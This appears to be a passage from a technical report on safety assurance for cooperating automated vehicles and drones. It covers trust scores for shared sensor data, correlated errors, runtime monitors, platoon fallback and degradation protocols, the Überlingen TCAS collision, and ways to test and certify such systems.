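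MATE uses data from the sender's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to work out what the sender should have detected. Many earlier methods assumed that every sensor covers a full circle, so they would penalise a car for not reporting a cyclist hidden behind a bus.

The two kinds of score depend on each other, so MATE updates them in turn. Hallyburton and Pajic can't prove that the scores settle on the right values, because a sender may start giving false data at any moment. In their experiments, though, the scores settled quickly. They treat the scores as statistically independent to keep the calculation manageable, although they acknowledge the scores may be correlated.

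The tests of MATE used simulated city junctions with four senders each. In one case, a sender reported stationary objects that didn't exist. MATE removed 94 per cent of the resulting increase in error, on a measure that combines wrong positions with missing and invented objects. When two of the four senders reported invented moving objects, it removed 76 per cent of the increase on average. In a third case, one sender left out two real objects. The combined picture hardly changed, because the other senders could see those objects, but MATE still identified the faulty sender.

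MATE needs several senders with overlapping views, because nothing can confirm or contradict a report of an object that only one sender can see. If several senders report the same false object, each report makes the others look more credible. Hallyburton and Pajic left the problem of false reports about a sender's field of view for later work.

### One false report among many true ones

A single trust score per sender can stay high even when the sender repeatedly reports something false. This is a serious safety problem because the false report might concern a car approaching the junction. Suppose a sender reports 20 objects in each frame, or sensor snapshot, and one of them is always false. After ten frames, it has 190 confirmed reports and 10 contradicted ones. If α and β both start at 1 and each report has full weight, the sender's score is 191/202, or 0.95. After 100 frames, the score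 is still 0.95.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a remedy called SABER (Selective Agent–object Bayesian Estimation of Reliability). SABER keeps MATE's scores as a first tier and adds a second tier that gives a sender a separate score for each suspicious object. In the example, the score for the false object alone would be 1/12, or about 0.08, after ten frames.

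SABER keeps a running total for each pair of sender and object to decide which objects to examine more closely. The total rises whenever the sender omits an object it should have seen, or reports one that doesn't match any established object. It falls otherwise, but never below zero. The effect of occasional mistakes therefore fades, while repeated ones push the total over a threshold and trigger the examination. To limit false alarms, SABER examines only objects near at least one of the senders.

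In the second tier, SABER compares the sender's reports about the object with evidence from the other senders only. A contradiction counts more when that evidence is strong, and SABER also counts contradictions it detected before the threshold was reached. The sender's lowest score for any object under examination limits how much SABER trusts the sender overall, so correct reports about other objects can't make up for the false one.

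Liu and colleagues tested SABER on OPV2V, a public set of simulated traffic scenes, using scenes with three to five connected vehicles. They prepared 688 cases, 341 in which one vehicle left out real objects and 347 in which it reported invented ones. Each case began with ten normal frames, followed by ten with false data. These are the results when vehicles shared lists of objects and one object was false:

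| False data | Method | False senders flagged | Other senders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object left out | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Real object left out | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Invented object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Invented object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE detected omissions slightly better but wrongly flagged about four times as many vehicles. It detected invented objects poorly because a new object has no history and the false sender's own reports count as evidence that the object exists. When Liu and colleagues let SABER count the sender's own reports too, its detection of invented objects fell from 100 per cent to zero at the same threshold.

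Further tests covered vehicles that share intermediate data from their neural networks instead of finished lists. These tests added two methods, ROBOSAC, which accepts groups of vehicles whose detections agree with the receiver's, and LUCIA, which checks the shared data for unusual differences. In one test with a single invented object, SABER flagged 87.6 per cent of false senders, MATE 34.3, LUCIA 27.1 and ROBOSAC 1.9. ROBOSAC flagged so few because it compares whole sets of detections, which one wrong object barely changes. LUCIA did best when the false data disturbed a sender's whole picture of the scene, flagging 90.9 per cent against SABER's 85.9.

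SABER needs time as well as other observers. When vehicles shared object lists and the false data lasted five frames, it flagged 75 per cent of vehicles that left out an object but only 1.2 per cent of those that invented one. With seven frames, it flagged 27 per cent of those that invented one. At ten frames a second, a van driving at 58 km/h covers 16 metres in ten frames, more than the whole stretch that the roadside camera monitored for it.

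If no other vehicle can see the disputed object, SABER can't judge the report. If only one other vehicle can see it, and that vehicle and the reporting one have similar records, SABER may be unable to tell which is wrong. The tests also assume that only one vehicle sends false data. Liu and colleagues state that their results neither show that SABER is ready for use nor guarantee that vehicles avoid collisions.

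### Why agreement can mislead

Comparing neighbours' claims works best when the cause of one neighbour's error doesn't affect the others. *SafeCoop* (2025) describes a system in which a language model looks for messages that disagree with the majority. According to the paper, this finds isolated outliers but remains vulnerable to some attacks, so the system also compares each message with the receiver's own observations and with the sender's previous message.

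Accidental faults can mislead a majority too. Suppose two sources each make an error once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 0.001 × 0.001 of all cases, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each source's errors have a cause that affects both. The chance that both are wrong is then:

```
shared cause:        0.05 × 0.001     = 50   in a million
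separate causes:     (0.95 × 0.001)²  =  0.9 in a million
total                                 ≈ 51   in a million
```

The small share of errors with a common cause makes joint errors about 51 times as common as they would be if the sources were independent. Adding a third source with the same weakness hardly helps, because all three would still be wrong together in about 50 cases in a million, whereas three independent sources would all be wrong in only one case in a billion. To keep the rate of joint errors for two sources below two in a million, engineers would have to show that no more than about 0.1 per cent of the errors have a common cause.

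Vehicles in a fleet can make the same mistake for many reasons. Ten vans that run the same neural network may all fail to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of glass. If they use the same map, they may all report that a road is open when builders closed it yesterday. Competing makers may share a supplier, and a faulty software update can reach thousands of vehicles overnight. Vehicles may also repeat one another's claims. Hallyburton and Pajic describe how networks can count the same information twice when data pass through several participants.

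A trust score can make shared errors worse. Suppose four cars with the same detector overlook a pedestrian, and a fifth car with a different sensor correctly reports the pedestrian. A comparison among neighbours would reject that report by four votes to one and lower the fifth car's trust score.

A relying system shouldn't let a majority overrule a credible report of an obstacle. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than hitting a person, so the system should need strong evidence before it treats a road as clear and much less before it slows down. But a single faulty or hostile sender can then hold up traffic. A trust score can help the system learn to ignore a sender whose reported obstacles repeatedly turn out not to exist.

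Engineers can also check whether sources that are likely to fail differently agree. Agreement between a radar and a camera from different suppliers is better evidence than agreement between two identical cameras, although heavy rain may affect both. The dependency graph shows some of what the sources share, but training data rarely appear in it unless someone adds them.

### Can a trust score support a safety guarantee?

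One reason to use a score is that safety guarantees, such as integrity levels and ADS-B's quality fields, are already statistical. Another is that a score uses evidence that didn't exist when an assessor approved the machine. Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, propose that machines reason about safety together as they operate, because certificates cover only foreseen combinations. The sources of uncertainty they list include limited knowledge of how trustworthy other parties' information is.

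In one example, three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. A Bayesian network combines reports of which tools still work to determine whether production can continue, the robots must swap tasks, or they must stop. It gave the expected answer in six published tests. But the tests relied on the assumption that the robots' reports were true, so they show how to combine claims but not how to detect false ones.

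A trust score of 0.95 means that comparisons have mostly confirmed the sender's reports, which is not enough to support a guarantee. The score doesn't limit how large the next error might be, and it doesn't mean that the next report has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident. It may also be based on easy cases, such as parked cars in full view, while the guarantee must also hold for hard ones, such as a child in shadow.

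The available tests are also far too small to provide strong assurance, which on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale requires a failure rate of one in a billion. SABER flagged the false sender in all 347 cases with an invented object. Even if these cases were independent samples of real traffic, this would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the method misses fewer than about 1 in 115.

False alarms also limit the benefit. In the scenes with omitted objects, SABER wrongly flagged about 1.5 per cent of vehicles before any false data appeared. At that rate, if one neighbour in 1,000 sends false data, a check of 1,000 neighbours would flag about 15 correct senders along with the false one. Each wrong flag removes information that might have been useful.

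The objections rule out using a high score in place of a guarantee. For example, a follower shouldn't close its gap to 16 metres just because the leader has been reliable all morning. The objections are much weaker against using a low score to withdraw trust from a sender that already has an approved guarantee. If false reports occurred once in 100,000 hours and a check caught 90 per cent of them in time, the check would fail to catch one in time only once in a million hours. To claim that improvement, engineers would have to show that the check and the report don't fail for the same reason.

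### When a verified monitor may use less-assured information

A related question arises inside a single vehicle, where a simple, carefully verified monitor often supervises a complex learned system. Designers normally don't let the monitor use the learned system's output, because a fault in that system could then disable the monitor too. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) derives conditions under which the monitor may use some of that output.

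Their monitor detects obstacles with lidar and brakes if the learned system has missed one. By itself it can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it often stops for cars parked beside the road. The learned system does detect lanes. To decide whether the monitor may use this information, Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of which functions depend on which and find where the information comes from relative to the function under supervision, in this case the learned obstacle detector:

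- If neither function depends on the other, the monitor may use the information. They place lane detection here.
- If the obstacle detector depends on the source of the information, the monitor may not use it, because one fault could then defeat both the detector and the monitor.
- If the source depends on the obstacle detector, they exclude it for now, because the link would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

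Under the first condition, the original guarantee survives: if only the learned obstacle detector fails, the monitor still prevents a collision. The price appears when lane detection fails as well. Let f1 be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, f2 the same for an obstacle fault, and f3 the probability that a lane fault corrupts the monitor. With both functions faulty, the probability of an unsafe action is:

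| Design | Formula | If f1, f2 and f3 are all 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f1 + f2 − f1·f2 | 0.75 |
| Monitor that ignores lanes | f1 | 0.50 |
| Monitor that uses lanes | f1 + f2·f3 − f1·f2·f3 | 0.625 |

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both versions of the monitor, one that used lanes and one that ignored them, stopped the vehicle every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no version crashed. The vehicle finished its route in seven of ten runs with the monitor that used lanes and in one of ten with the monitor that ignored them.

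The result depends on the strong assumptions that obstacles don't move towards the vehicle, sensors don't fail, and lane detection is correct in the situations tested. "Independent" means only that neither function uses the other's output. Their errors may still be correlated, because both functions belong to one learned driving model and use the same sensor data, so an unusual scene might cause errors in both at once.

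Engineers can't apply the guarantee directly to neighbouring vehicles. Bansal and colleagues justify trusting lane detection partly by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. A truck that can drive alone doesn't depend on its neighbour's reports like this, so using them in the monitor would give the truck a new way to fail.

The rule about shared sources still applies. If the follower's computer sets the gap from the leader's reported speed, and a monitor checks that gap against the same report, one false message can make both wrong. The monitor should instead calculate the leader's speed from the follower's own radar. It can still use the leader's report to lengthen the gap, because a false report could then make the gap longer than necessary but never shorter than the radar-based calculation allows.

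## Responding when a claim is withdrawn, lost or false

A follower that checks the leader's reports against its own radar will sometimes find that it can no longer rely on them. How it should respond, and how quickly, depends on whether the claim was withdrawn, lost or false.

### Four ways a claim can fail

| What has happened | Example with the two trucks | What the follower observes |
|---|---|---|
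| The leader withdraws the claim | The leader loses its wheel sensors and now guarantees a speed error of at most 4 km/h instead of 2 | A valid message with a weaker guarantee |
| The claim stops arriving | Interference blocks the radio | Silence that outlasts the claim's validity time |
| The claim is false, but the follower believes it | The reported speed is 5 km/h too high | Nothing unusual, until its own measurements contradict the report |
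| The trucks disagree about the claim's status | The follower has given up on the radio link, while the leader still treats it as sound | Nothing that reveals the disagreement |

A withdrawal is the easiest failure to handle, because the leader can announce the change and keep to the old guarantee for a short notice period. If the leader goes silent, the follower cannot tell whether the cause is a jammed radio, an obstacle between the antennas or a failed computer, so it has to prepare for the worst of them.

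The follower gets no notice when a claim is false, so the gap must include enough margin to cover the error until the follower detects it. The follower should then drop that claim and every other claim that depends on the same faulty part. For example, if the leader reports the wrong speed because of a faulty wheel sensor, a braking limit that it enforces with that sensor is also no longer reliable.

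Two trucks with identical monitoring software can disagree about the state of the radio link between them, partly because a link can work better in one direction than in the other. In *The Challenge of Safety Tactics Synchronization for Cooperative Systems*, Lisova and Girs give the example of a follower that detects a failed link and decides to leave the platoon. The leader hasn't detected the failure, so it doesn't tell the other vehicles to make room. They want manufacturers to agree on a common set of responses, how to judge a link and when to act. The right response also depends on the cause of the failure, because restarting the computers may fix a software fault but can help an intruder who is still in the network.

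### A time budget for the follower

The safe-distance calculation allowed 0.5 seconds between the leader starting to brake and the follower doing so, and every extra 0.1 seconds requires about 2.6 metres more gap. Suppose the radio fails just as the leader starts to brake at 6.5 m/s². The follower can react to the missing messages or to its radar:

| Step | Reacting to missing messages | Reacting to radar |
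|---|---|---|
| Message timeout | 0.4 s | None |
| Leader's speed changes by 3.5 km/h, enough to raise an alarm | None | 0.15 s |
| Majority vote over three samples | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Computing and applying the brakes | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 0.8 s | 0.55 s |
| Extra gap compared with 0.5 s | 8.0 m | 1.3 m |

The timeout follows *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, in which Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann judge a link by the number of consecutive messages it has lost. They avoid using an average delivery rate because it can hide a current outage. At ten messages a second, a threshold of four missing messages means 0.4 seconds of silence.

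The vote prevents one bad sample from triggering the brakes. At ten samples a second, a change that happens just after one sample won't show up until the next, up to 0.1 seconds later. The follower then needs another 0.1 seconds to get a majority, because the two older samples still outvote the new one.

A shorter timeout saves distance but causes more false alarms. If each message had a 15 per cent chance of being lost, independently of the others, four in a row would be lost about every four minutes, and two in a row about every five seconds. The follower should therefore let its radar trigger braking without waiting for the timeout, and use the timeout for the less urgent decision to widen the gap.

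### A fallback within reach

Suppose the follower is 16.3 metres behind at 80 km/h, relying on the leader's guarantee that it will not brake harder than 6.5 m/s², when the messages stop. Widening the gap to the 29.1 metres needed in the worst case would take about 15 seconds. The follower can become safe much sooner by braking gently, because a slower truck needs less room to stop. If it slows at 2 m/s², after 1.4 seconds it is travelling at 70 km/h with a gap of about 18 metres, and can stop in time even if the leader brakes at 9.81 m/s². The follower also needs 0.8 seconds to detect the loss of messages and react, so the leader's guarantee must hold for about 2.2 seconds after its last message.

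The follower can do all this with its own brakes and sensors. A fallback that needs the neighbour's help may be unavailable when the follower needs it, because the neighbour or the link to it has failed. Leaving the platoon is a poor fallback because it needs the vehicles on either side to make room first.

In *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, each vehicle checks its cruise controller's command every 0.1 seconds before carrying it out. It calculates where it would go if it followed the command for one step and then braked fully. It accepts the command only if it would stay behind the rearmost position that any vehicle ahead could reach. Otherwise, it searches for the mildest command that meets this condition.

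In one simulation, two trucks approached a slower vehicle that then braked as hard as it could, and neither truck hit anything. The cruise controller often proposed unsafe commands for the second truck, but the commands that replaced them usually involved braking at less than 1 m/s². Each round of calculation took under 80 milliseconds, within the 0.1-second interval.

A hazard can also appear when the platoon already has a poor communication link. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann therefore designed an emergency stop that works with good, fair and poor links. When the leader detects a hazard, it immediately brakes gently and broadcasts a time for full braking. Each follower brakes gently when it receives the warning, and at the set time they all brake at 8 m/s². The last vehicle immediately brakes fully because no platoon member is behind it. A vehicle that misses the warning can still react using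 its radar, because the vehicle ahead is braking only gently.

This scheme protects the followers but increases the risk to whatever is in front of the leader. The simulations use a wait of 0.43 seconds for the closest spacing and 1.12 seconds for wider ones. At 100 km/h, with gentle braking at 2 m/s², the longer wait increases the leader's stopping distance from 48 metres to 71.

### Stepping down by degrees

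A truck on a motorway shouldn't stop because of one lost link. Engineers instead define a degradation cascade, an ordered list of operating modes with rules for stepping down to the best one that is still safe. Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser, in *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, developed one using model cars:

1. In platoon mode, a car receives messages from the leader and from the car ahead. It recognises braking within 30 milliseconds and keeps more than 20 metres away.
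2. If it loses the leader, it relies on messages from the car ahead. It then has 60 milliseconds to recognise braking and keeps more than 30 metres away.
3. If it loses that link too, it uses only its own distance sensor and keeps a longer gap.
4. If the sensor fails, it asks a person to take over. If nobody does so in time, it slows to a standstill.

The car has to switch modes within 10 milliseconds, but the gap takes much longer to grow. Just after the switch, the target gap is 30 metres but the car is still only 20 metres behind, so sudden braking ahead could cause a crash. Sljivo and colleagues treat this interval as a separate hazardous state. They want engineers to estimate how often it occurs and how long it lasts, and to compare the result with the acceptable hazard rate.

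They tested the rules in simulation but did not prove them, and two of their simplified examples contain problems. One guarantees that a car in platoon mode will stop with at least 2 metres to spare, but it sets no speed limit and allows a car that brakes at 5 m/s² to follow one that brakes at 8 m/s². At 80 km/h, a car starting 20 metres behind would stop with only 0.8 metres to spare. The other moves a car from the second mode to the third when its distance sensor fails, but the third mode depends on that sensor, so the car would immediately have to step down again.

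A driverless vehicle can't ask a person to take over, so Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues (2019), in *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons*, look for a second source of each piece of information. For instance, if a car loses contact with the car ahead, the leader can forward the missing messages. Each substitute is slower or less precise, so the car adds a fixed delay to its assumed reaction time and lengthens its gap to match. If three failures add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, their formula adds 8.9 metres to the gap at 80 km/h. When no acceptable substitute remains, the car warns other road users and stops as far to the right as possible.

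Adding up delays lets engineers handle many combinations of failures without writing a separate rule for each. But the formula assumes that all the cars brake about equally hard, and two trucks from different fleets may not. Zarrouki and colleagues also assume that something else detects every fault quickly and reliably. They used 11 contracts to guide simulation tests of the controller, which did not cover fault detection.

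In *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation*, Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues simulated a cascade that responds to lost messages. Eight vehicles drove in a line while the leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and 50 other vehicles crowded the radio channel. Without the manager, a platoon with 5-metre gaps crashed after 58 seconds, when one vehicle hit the one ahead and two more ran into them. With 10-metre gaps, the last vehicle crashed after about 95 seconds.

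The manager checked the links every 0.1 seconds. In one setting, a vehicle that lost two messages in a row widened its gap by a quarter. If it lost more, it switched to a controller that needed fewer messages. The vehicle could do without the leader's messages at a gap of about 17 metres and without any messages at 28 metres. No vehicles collided in the same scenarios when the manager was running, whether it tolerated two or three lost messages.

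These results cover cruising only, since Hasan and colleagues left emergency braking for later work. With 5-metre gaps, the simulated vehicles often switched back and forth as their links improved and worsened. This kept the average gap short, but each switch changed the speed of a vehicle that others were following. A truck should therefore widen its gap promptly and wait for a sustained improvement before closing it again.

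### Agreeing while messages go missing

Vehicles can't rely on a vote to decide when to step down, because the votes may go missing too. A theorem in distributed computing shows that if messages can be lost, no procedure can guarantee agreement. With r rounds of messages, the probability of disagreement can be at least 1/(r + 1), so even nine rounds may leave a 10 per cent chance of disagreement.

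Morales-Ponce, Schiller and Falcone (2014), in *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction in the Presence of Communication Failures*, accept that vehicles will sometimes disagree and limit how long the disagreement lasts. Their protocol works in short rounds:

1. Each vehicle repeatedly broadcasts the highest service level it can support and passes on the values it has received from others.
2. A vehicle that has everyone's value at the end of the round adopts the lowest of them.
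3. A vehicle that is missing a value adopts the basic level, in which it relies on its own sensors. It broadcasts that level in the next round.

Suppose the second truck misses a value in round 20. It drops to the basic level for round 21, while the others may continue at the top level. During round 21, each of the others either receives the second truck's basic level or misses its message. In both cases it drops to the basic level, so all the trucks use that level in round 22, after disagreeing for only one round.

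This matters when the truck behind cannot detect the reason for stepping down. Suppose the middle truck of three loses the leader's messages just as the leader brakes for a pedestrian. The middle truck switches to its basic mode, which allows harder braking. The third truck has no information about this and is still following at the short gap. With the protocol, an earlier lost message would already have made all three trucks start to widen their gaps. Morales-Ponce and colleagues acknowledge that the danger remains if the second failure comes within two rounds of the first.

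In the simulations, 14 to 17 per cent of messages were lost. With rounds of at least 260 milliseconds and at least four vehicles, the vehicles agreed on the top level more than 98 per cent of the time. Larger groups tended to do better because more vehicles could pass on a missing value. If the vehicles spent the remaining 2 per cent at the basic level, two rounds at a time, they would drop to it about 140 times an hour. Longer rounds make these drops rarer but let each disagreement last longer. The fallback also needs synchronised clocks, so it depends on satellites if the vehicles get the time from them.

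Mair and Althoff's protocol handles changes to a braking limit differently. It doesn't require vehicles to agree at the same moment, because the order of steps keeps them safe:

- A vehicle that wants to limit itself to weaker braking checks that it could still stop behind those ahead. The vehicles behind only become safer, so it doesn't need their permission.
- A vehicle that wants to be able to brake harder asks every coupled follower first. Each follower confirms only when its gap is large enough, slowing down gradually if necessary. The vehicle adopts the new limit after all of them have confirmed.

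If the request is lost, the vehicle keeps its old braking limit. If a confirmation is lost, the follower has prepared for harder braking than will occur, which is safe. Time stamps prevent an old confirmation from authorising a new request. Mair and Althoff prove that a vehicle never brakes harder than its followers assume, even if messages arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

The benefit is large because the protocol otherwise assumes that a vehicle ahead might brake at 12 m/s². If a truck communicates a braking limit of 6 m/s², its calculated minimum stopping distance from 80 km/h rises from 20.6 metres to 41.1, so the truck behind can follow about 20 metres closer.

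Morales-Ponce and colleagues treat a loss of messages as a reason to step down, whereas Mair and Althoff leave the last agreed limit in force. The first rule suits a speed report, which describes the present and is soon out of date, so it cannot be relied on once messages stop. The second suits a braking limit, because this is a promise about what the leader will do, and the leader can keep it even if its radio fails.

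However, the promise doesn't apply if the leader hits something, and the message warning the other vehicles of the collision may be lost. The proof also assumes that every vehicle can determine how hard it can brake, but ENSEMBLE's researchers had no reliable way to estimate this.

### When one party doesn't follow the plan

On the night of 1 July 2002, a coordinated response between two aircraft failed near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS, which lets two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres by exchanging radio messages. TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

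A few seconds earlier, an air traffic controller who could not see the TCAS advice had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The advice to the Boeing was safe only if the Tupolev climbed. The two TCAS units had coordinated their advice on that basis, but the Tupolev's crew was following a different instruction. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crews had no clear rule about which instruction took priority.

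The International Civil Aviation Organization then made it clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else. Engineers also improved the software. The earlier version could reverse its advice in some cases, but not when both aircraft were descending almost side by side. Version 7.1 detects when one aircraft isn't following its advice and can reverse its advice to the other.

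Both changes also apply to ground vehicles. A truck needs a fixed rule for when its platoon and its driver or control centre give conflicting instructions. It also has to check that its neighbours are carrying out the agreed manoeuvre, because a radio confirmation shows only that they received the plan.

### A drone that landed with a neighbour's help

The SESAME project tried a drone fallback that depends on neighbouring drones. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, describe three drones searching an area for people after a disaster. A ConSert for each drone combines its navigation accuracy with the estimated reliability of its battery, motors and communications. The result determines whether the drone continues, holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing. Another certificate, for the whole mission, determines whether the remaining drones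 can take over the tasks of one that drops out.

In one scenario, an attacker sent false messages that pushed a drone off its planned path. Security software detected the attack, and the ConSerts triggered collaborative localisation. In this method, nearby drones find the affected one with their cameras, estimate its distance from the images and calculate its position from their own. A nearby drone guided the affected one to a landing without satellite positioning.

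A drone without satellite positioning can't always fall back to a safe state without help. Its certificate makes emergency landing the default if its neighbours fail too. A single successful landing doesn't show how often the method works. The neighbours also exchanged data through ROS, the robot software whose messages the attacker had forged. An attacker with wider access might have falsified the neighbours' help as well.

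In another scenario, overheating after 250 seconds cut one drone's battery charge from 80 to 40 per cent. Without the SESAME software, the drone returned to base for a new battery, which the researchers estimated would take 60 seconds. With it, the drone flew on and finished its mission at about 510 seconds. Nikolaou and colleagues report availability of about 91 per cent with the software and 80 per cent without it.

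The drone gained that time because it was set to continue until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, which happened at about the time the mission ended. Such a high risk could be defensible over empty ground, but not over the survivors and rescuers the drones are there to help. The comparison also covers only one battery failure at one moment, and a slower or faster battery change would alter the baseline. Nikolaou and colleagues used both field tests and simulations, but they don't state which produced these figures.

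### How one withdrawal spreads

In the three-truck example, the third truck relies on the second truck's guarantee to stay within a braking limit, which the second truck can keep only while its gap to the leader is safe. If the leader loses its wheel sensors, the second truck needs 1.2 metres more gap. If it doesn't have that extra room, it has to withdraw its guarantee, and the third truck must widen its gap too. If the second truck already keeps 1.2 metres in reserve, its guarantee still holds and the third truck doesn't have to do anything. A small reserve at each link can therefore stop a withdrawal from spreading.

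Each link also adds a delay. If a truck needs 0.3 seconds to receive a withdrawal, confirm it and send its own, the last of ten trucks learns of the leader's fault 2.7 seconds later. The leader's notice period has to cover that delay as well as the time the last truck needs to reach its fallback. Designers can shorten the delay by having the leader send the withdrawal directly to every truck, if all of them are in radio range.

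A fallback can also weaken the communication links that other vehicles depend on. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann point out that when one vehicle widens its gap, those behind it end up farther from the leader and may lose more of its messages. Those vehicles then widen their own gaps, which lengthens the platoon further. Similarly, Sljivo and colleagues note that a car may avoid an accident only by braking so hard that the cars behind it crash.

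The most serious problem arises when a shared cause triggers many fallbacks at once. Suppose a jammer blocks the radios of five trucks travelling at 80 km/h, and each follower opens its gap by driving 10 km/h slower than the truck ahead. The second truck slows to 70 km/h, the third to 60, the fourth to 50 and the fifth to 40. Each truck responds correctly to the one in front, but the fifth ends up driving very slowly in fast motorway traffic. Jamming could also deprive all three drones of satellite positioning, and then none could determine its own position well enough to guide the others.

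On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in parts of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Asking for confirmation was a reasonable fallback for one car, but so many cars asked at once that staff answered late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

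Designers can reduce the danger by fixing in advance the order in which trucks widen their gaps. If the five trucks do this one at a time from the front, with those behind matching the speed of the truck ahead, none has to slow much below 70 km/h. Each truck needs about 7 seconds, so the platoon takes about half a minute. The last truck spends most of that time at a gap that was safe only while the withdrawn claim held. It should therefore have the largest reserve from the start, or the platoon should be short enough for every truck to reach its fallback before the notice period ends.

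## Testing the arrangement and judging its safety case

A truck maker can test its follower behind its own leader, but not behind a leader that another company will start selling in three years. The maker does know which claim any such leader will have to make before the follower relies on it, so engineers can build simulated leaders from that claim and test the follower against them.

### Test partners built from the claim

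With this approach, the makers in the earlier farming illustration would test 265 tractors, implements and receivers separately against the agreed claims, instead of testing 200,000 combinations.

For the follower in the platoon certificates, the simulated leaders could include these:

| Simulated leader | What it does | The follower passes if |
|---|---|---|
| At the limits | Reports 80 km/h while travelling at 78, with messages 299 ms old, then brakes at 9.81 m/s² | It stops without touching the leader |
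| Withdrawing | Weakens its guarantee from 2 km/h to 4 | It has 1.2 m more gap before the notice period ends |
| Late | Sends messages that take 310 ms | It stops relying on them |
| Missing | Goes silent just as it starts to brake | Its radar triggers the brakes within 0.55 s |
| False | Guarantees 2 km/h, but reports a speed 6 km/h too high under a valid signature | Its gap is still safe |
| Unauthorised | Guarantees 1 km/h, which is not on its approved list | It rejects the message |

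The first row describes the worst leader that still meets its guarantees. A follower that can safely follow this leader should be able to follow any better one, provided the danger always increases with the error. Engineers have to check this condition too, because software with several modes can behave worst in the middle of the error range. For example, if the leader's error hovers around 2 km/h, the follower might switch repeatedly between its two gaps. Combinations of values also need testing, and five quantities, each at its best or worst value, give 32 cases.

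In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, notes that manufacturers may not want to show one another how their systems behave. A central regulator could collect the details and simulate mixed traffic, but it might be unwilling or unable to do so. Otherwise, each manufacturer can treat other companies' systems as essentially unpredictable and test how its own product copes with them, including with any input it receives through the shared interface. The club adds that engineers easily forget interactions with other copies of their own product, which may be running older software.

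If the follower's engineers misread the leader's claim, they will probably build the same misreading into the simulated leader. A follower that treats "2" as kilometres per hour would then pass every simulated test and fail on the road behind a leader whose "2" is in metres per second. The test partner should therefore come from someone else, such as the leader's maker or the body that defined the terms. AEF's laboratories already supply test partners for communication between tractors and implements.

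These tests show whether the follower responds correctly to a false claim, but they provide almost no evidence about how often claims will be false. Even if the runs were a fair sample of real driving, it would take about 3,000 runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. Evidence for the much lower rates associated with an integrity level has to come from the leader's maker.

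### Checking the certificate and its monitor

The follower's response also depends on the program that evaluates its certificate. Fraunhofer IESE divides ConSert checking into three layers: the model's contents, its translation into code, and the monitor that runs on the machine.

Only people can check the certificate's contents, by comparing its conditions with the safety analysis. The translation is easier to check, because engineers can test every combination of inputs. The follower's certificate has four true-or-false inputs: whether the leader's error is within 2 km/h, whether it is within 4 km/h, whether the message delay is below 300 milliseconds, and whether the follower's own speed measurement is healthy. That makes 16 combinations, or 81 if each input can also be unknown. A certificate with 20 true-or-false inputs has about a million combinations, which a computer can still test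 quickly.

An exhaustive test includes combinations that should never occur. In four of the 16, the evidence places the leader's error within 2 km/h but not within 4 km/h. In one of those four, the certificate as written grants high-quality platooning despite this contradiction. A cautious design would add a rule to treat contradictory evidence as unknown.

Engineers should run the same combinations on the processor that the truck will use, to check the logic of the compiled code as well. Timing needs a separate test. To measure the slowest case, Fraunhofer IESE set all pieces of evidence to false and joined them with an OR gate, so the program could not stop early.

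The running monitor can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. Testers can disconnect a wheel sensor, stop a clock or replay an old message, and check whether the right condition changes. Because the monitor takes a majority vote over recent samples, one bad sample should not change the result, but a lasting fault should change it within the time the designers allowed.

### A roadside unit that overrides unsafe cars

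Three recent studies tested whole groups of cooperating vehicles, all in the CARLA driving simulator. Hawkins and colleagues accept simulation as evidence in a safety case only with a justification that it represents the real operating conditions well enough, so the results below would need that justification before they could be used as evidence.

*CoSafe*, from November 2026, puts a computer at the roadside in charge of safety for every automated car nearby. It works in a repeating cycle:

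1. Each car sends the roadside unit its position, speed, planned path and a processed view of its surroundings.
2. The unit merges these with its own sensor data and predicts how everything will move over the next three seconds.
3. It looks for collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and cars standing still for no reason.
4. For each car whose plan is unsafe, it generates several alternative paths, one of which is simply to brake. It then searches for the best combination in which no two paths conflict.
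5. It sends each unsafe car its new path, which the car follows in place of its own plan. The other cars carry on.

The researchers tried this with seven driving systems on up to 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars. Across all seven, collisions fell from 371 to 30. For three of the systems, they could also compare *CoSafe* with ARGUS, an earlier method that protects each car separately:

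| Protection, three driving systems | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
| ARGUS, each car separately | 61 | 40 |
| *CoSafe*, all cars together | 20 | 8 |

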